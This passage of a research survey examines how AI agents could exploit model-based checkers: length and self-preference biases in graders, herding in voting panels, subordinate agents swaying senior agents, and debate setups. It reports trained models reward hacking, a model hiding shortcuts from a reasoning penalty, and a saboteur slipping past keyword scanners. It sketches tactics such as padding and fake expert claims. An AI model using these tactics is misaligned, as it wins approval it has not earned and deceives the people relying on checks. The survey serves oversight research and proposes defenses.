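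Project Deal involved real goods and real money, but the stakes were small and the participants were colleagues. One of them told Claude that he wanted people to see him as nice, not as a haggler. Agents working for competing companies might have had more reason to study one another.

The Arena's long games would suit a test with swapped histories, like the one for the two bicycle sellers. Researchers could copy a game halfway through the year and change the agent's record of its rival. In the first copy, the record would show that the rival rarely checks prices, and in the second, that it checks every day and retaliates. An agent that uses what it learns about its rivals should break more agreements in the first copy.

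## Models that check other models

In the AI Village, the winning saboteur got past programs that scanned only for certain words. Developers often use a checker for this kind of job, meaning a model that grades, reviews or monitors another model's work. An agent that exploits a checker's habits gets undeserved approval for its work, which harms whoever relies on the verdict.

An agent can learn to exploit a checker's quirk only if the quirk is stable and the agent has repeated contact with the checker, feedback about what it approves, and a reason to seek approval instead of just doing the work well. Many current checkers have measurable quirks. The other conditions depend on how the checker is used, and they hold most fully when a developer uses its verdicts to train the model it checks.

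### Training against a grader

In the simplest arrangement, one model grades another's answers. Suppose a research agent writes reports on suppliers for a grader that gives long reports higher scores. After a few dozen reports, the agent may notice the pattern and start padding its reports. If it would write short reports for a grader that scored those higher, it is exploiting the grader in the full sense.

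Training can produce the same padded reports without any reasoning about the grader. The developer has the model write thousands of reports, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely, so the model may end up padding everything it writes. The learning then happens in the training process, much as it did in the selectors that Mammadli and colleagues tested. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by announcing a new grader with different scoring criteria, since only a model that reasons about its grader would change its reports in response.

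An agent in ordinary use may never see its scores or have any stake in them, but in training the same grader may score every answer, and only the score counts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its grader. The grader, which had no answer key, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favorable votes became the reward.

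The model's accuracy on problems outside its training set peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted. This happened sooner with a weaker grader.

Training can also adapt a model to a check that its developer never meant to apply. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model discussed its shortcuts less but took more of them without mentioning them.

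### Preference for a model's own answers

A grader may favor answers that its own model wrote. This is hard to measure, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may simply be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around the problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. For each answer, self-preference is

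D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

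Simpler measures would have missed some of this self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, perhaps only because it is a strict marker, yet it ranked them above 93.7 percent of competing answers. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, though still above only 18.8 percent of competing answers.

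The doctors haven't finished their own review of the answers, so it isn't clear which judges were right. A model may also rank its own answer highly because it still judges the medical advice to be correct, rather than because it favors the style.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) found that self-preference largely disappeared when models judged selections of story ideas instead of writing. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 ideas from the same list of 200, then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the right model 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. After correction for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.18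 points if two judges that gave nearly everything similar ratings are included.

If the preference does depend on the writing, an agent could try to exploit it by having the grader's model rewrite the agent's reports. Neither experiment tested this.

### Position, length and authority

Older models used as graders often favored an answer because of its position in a pair. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers and measured how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question without swapping. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one changed an extra 37 percent of its verdicts and the other an extra 21 percent. For five language models from 2026, the increase was at most 6 percent.

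Switching to a cheaper checker can bring the quirk back. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, but answer order affected all eight, with an excess of up to 24 percent. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 and 27 percent of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Switching to a cheaper version of the same checker may therefore create a new weakness.

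A model that judges other models' answers can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts with a reliability of 0.992, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions in which answers appeared. An agent submitting its own work seldom controls the order of the answers, so it could rarely exploit this bias.

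Evidence on whether judge models favor longer answers is mixed. In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, those twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, but they may also have been more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by padding some answers and cutting others short. All five of its judges usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. In a 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, all five language models stopped preferring some of the better answers once those answers were padded.

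Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But they used ordinary pairs of answers, so a dislike of padding could have canceled out a preference for completeness. An agent that pads every report would score higher with some graders and lower with others, so it would have to learn which kind of grader it faced.

Claims of authority can also backfire. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges tend to distrust answers with invented citations. Adding such a citation to the better answer lowered the typical typed model's accuracy from 66 to 41 percent. An emotional tone hurt an answer in much the same way. These quirks give an agent a reason to avoid fake sources and angry language in its own work. An agent could use them to win undeservedly only if it could insert fake sources or angry language into a rival's answer.

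Saying that experts agree works better, at least on older models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that nine people or nine other language models had all given the same answer. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when the group did.

| Task | Nine experts were wrong | Nine language models were wrong |
|---|---|---|
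| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Questions that need several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgments | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The group didn't cause all of these errors. On reading comprehension, for example, the models were wrong about 11 percent of the time on their own. Even so, crediting answers to "experts" had a large effect, while crediting them to friends had about the same effect as crediting them to language models. The models had to reply with one word and couldn't check who the experts were. A research agent could just as easily write that nine industry analysts had endorsed its supplier.

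### Senior agents and their subordinates

In many agent teams, subordinate agents send reports to a senior agent, which turns them into a final answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether senior agents weigh these reports or just pass them along. They ran eight models through 12,392 episodes based on academic peer review, the US Supreme Court and UK parliamentary inquiries. They prepared the subordinates' reports in advance, so they could change one part and see how the senior agent's output changed.

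The peer-review test used 118 papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected. One agent read each paper and four reviews of it, then wrote a recommendation. A second agent made the final decision. Three of the reviews were vague and opposed the conference's real decision, while the fourth supported that decision and cited details from the paper. The second agent's decision agreed with the three vague reviews in 48 percent of cases.

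The reviews account for about 17 percentage points of the 48 percent disagreement, because the models disagreed with the conference 31 percent of the time when they saw only the paper. The difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. The conference's decision may also have been wrong in some cases.

In the parliamentary test, the senior agent wrote a report from the evidence of many witnesses. Two of the witnesses' claims each came with two limitations, such as a small sample. When the models cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 47 percent of the time. The table shows the results for both tests, with and without a short list of the senior agent's duties in its instructions.

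| Model | Followed the vague majority | Same, with duties listed | Dropped both limitations | Same, with duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
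| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 57% | 34% |

The parliamentary percentages are better for comparing models than for judging how bad the problem is. Three people labeled a sample of the reports, and their estimates of the rate of dropped limitations ranged from 14 to 85 percent.

Like the rules that Wang, Politi and colleagues gave to negotiators, the list of duties helped but did not solve the problem. When a majority argued in detail for the conference's real decision, the models agreed with it 99 percent of the time without the list, but 91 percent with it. If the real decisions were right, the list also made the models disagree with some majorities that were correct.

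Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In the court test, one side's lawyer misstated a fact about the case's history, but the case file had the correct version. Only 2.9 percent of 3,832 rulings repeated the error. The models may have remembered some of these famous cases instead of checking the file.

A subordinate seeking approval could exploit several of these tendencies. In a smaller test, the opposing majority prevailed in 28 percent of decisions when it outnumbered the dissenter two to one and in 62 percent at four to one. An agent that controlled several subordinates could therefore gain influence by having them all repeat its view. It could also make their arguments more specific. When two specific reviews argued against the real decision and faced two vague ones, the models sided with the specific reviews 51 percent of the time, compared with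 31 percent when they saw only the paper. A second layer of review gave little protection, since the second senior agent matched the first one's recommendation in 933 of 944 decisions.

Whether a subordinate would do any of this depends on the team. Subordinates in a long-running team work with the same senior agent repeatedly and can often see which reports it accepted. But they usually share the senior agent's goal, unless their owner rewards them for getting their reports accepted. Xie and colleagues fixed all the reports in advance, so no subordinate in their experiment could learn from earlier decisions.

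### Panels that can see earlier votes

A company might replace a single checker with a panel that votes. If the members vote separately, an agent needs to exploit a quirk that most of them share. If they can see earlier votes, the agent may only need to influence the first few.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured how much early recommendations matter. They used an AI music program to write lyrics for 48 new songs, then had agents take turns recommending songs. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose independently, and 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. In half of those groups, the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list.

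To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influenced group, *p*, with its share among the independent agents, *q*:

D = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

D is zero if each song's share is the same in both groups. If two songs split the independent vote evenly but one gets 90 percent in the influenced group, D is about 0.37. When the titles were in random order, the models' D averaged about nine times the level in an earlier experiment with people, and when the list was sorted by popularity, it averaged about four times.

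Small early leads often lasted. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the next 690 agents better than the independent vote did, for all 13 models. People's choices moved back toward their independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices showed no consistent movement back when the lists were sorted.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level with sorted lists. The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. There was also no correct answer, so a popular song might reasonably seem worth recommending, and a panel checking a math proof might behave differently. But if a panel did herd this way, an agent that could control or persuade its first few members would have influence far out of proportion to their number. Hashemi and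 colleagues didn't include an agent that tried this.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to supervise systems that know more than their judge. Two AI debaters argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws. But a debater also gains by learning what persuades the judge.

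Studies of debate from 2024 had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the relevant text, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy. When judges could see the same information as the debaters, a team led by Zachary Kenton found that debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

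A later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the proposer. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

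The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. In the successful combinations, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Accepting wrong solutions is the error an exploiter would want. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

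Carro and colleagues found that debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped people more reliably than they helped models. The debates concerned little-known scientific developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a wrong belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing from a single adviser, who might argue for either answer, didn't help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that chance could explain. These models had much less room to improve than the people did.

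An earlier experiment is more favorable to model judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent. Models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 percent accurate after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. That would favor the truth if the models' beliefs were usually correct, but the experiment used questions of opinion, so it did not test this.

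Debaters have the best chance to exploit their judge during training, because they face the same judge thousands of times and are rewarded for every win. In Kenton and colleagues' math experiment, a second copy of the trained model criticized each solution before the grader voted. If the writer's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Through training, it had learned to exploit the grader's preference for long criticisms.

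Limiting criticisms to 150 words restored the balance. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic, and didn't fall as training continued. The grader's verdicts also stayed closer to the truth. Debate therefore made the grader harder to exploit, but only after the researchers noticed and blocked one way of exploiting it. The limit could also keep a critic from fully explaining a complicated error.

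### Different models, hidden names and separate votes

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that include models from different families. On an eight-member panel, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answer would improve that answer's average rank by only about 0.4 places. Leaving Sol off the panel would remove this effect, but replacing it with its sibling Terra probably wouldn't, because judges also seemed to favor their siblings' answers. Judges ranked answers from their own family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure would have been about 0.6 if judges had been neutral toward their siblings' answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern among judges that handle images as well as text, where 9 of 12 comparisons between Qwen-based models showed favoritism.

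Different models can still make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If they always err together, the panel is no better than one judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that prompts that changed the typed models' verdicts also tended to change those of the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. A mixed panel can therefore reduce favoritism toward one model family but remain vulnerable to a misleading answer that works on most models.

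Hiding names does little to reduce self-preference that comes from the writing itself. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, judges favored their own answers by an average of 1.24 places when names were hidden and 1.15 when they were shown. But false labels can distort ratings. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The first label raised the average rating from about 4.5 to 4.9 on the seven-point scale, whoever had really made the selection. The two results are compatible if a model doesn't always recognize its own name. Hiding names is still worthwhile because an agent could otherwise pick whichever label worked best, as in Soffer and colleagues' conformity tests.

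There is stronger support for having checkers decide separately before they discuss anything. When Hashemi and colleagues' agents couldn't see earlier recommendations, randomly chosen halves of the same population gave almost the same results. Discussion can also reduce accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, a minority judge was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, though the opposite was true in panels of different models. No way of combining model judges, including separate votes, significantly improved accuracy, but confidence-weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

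Training can make checkers too dependent on one another. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer questions after seeing answers from two other agents, one always right and the other always wrong. On math problems, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 73 percent accuracy in this setup. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 5 percent, compared with 65 percent for a version trained to work alone.

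Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to have the model assess the other agents' past records before it sees their current answers. This raised an untrained Qwen 2.5-3B's score on programming problems from 50 to 76 percent. The method protects against agents that are usually wrong, but not against an agent that earns a good record before giving wrong answers.

### Checking against facts and people

An agent scored against an answer key can't gain by exploiting a grader's taste in writing. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the grader with an answer key, accuracy peaked at 77.3 percent, higher than with a grader or a debate. But the model trained with the answer key also showed a larger gap between its rewards on familiar and new problems than models trained with a grader. A program that checks supplier reports could compare every quoted price with the supplier's listing, but it couldn't detect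 whether a report had left out a better supplier. An agent trained only on the price check would not be rewarded for looking for one.

People can check a random sample of the work. Suppose an agent submits 20 false reports and a person checks 5 percent of all reports. If the person always recognizes a false one, the chance of catching the agent at least once is 64 percent. If the person misses 40 percent of the false reports they read, the chance falls to 46 percent. Random checks are useful because the agent can't tell which reports a person will check, but a single false report would still get through at least 95 percent of the time.

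People have exploitable habits too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, bad logic or a strong opening claim. These tactics moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show which tactics worked. It also included only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average effect could be smaller in unselected debates.

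Human checks can also measure how far to trust the checker, but the usual figures need care. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's preferences in 84.9 percent of comparisons. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

where *a* is the actual rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance. Gemini's kappa was only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance. But if chance agreement is one-third, as they suggest, agreement of 84.9 percent gives a kappa of 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of the agreement rate but apparently kept in kappa.

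Even an accurate agreement rate describes only how the checker handles ordinary answers. Kenton and colleagues' grader became less accurate as the model learned what the grader would accept, so a check made before training would have overstated its later accuracy. People would need to keep reviewing samples of new answers, especially those the checker had approved.
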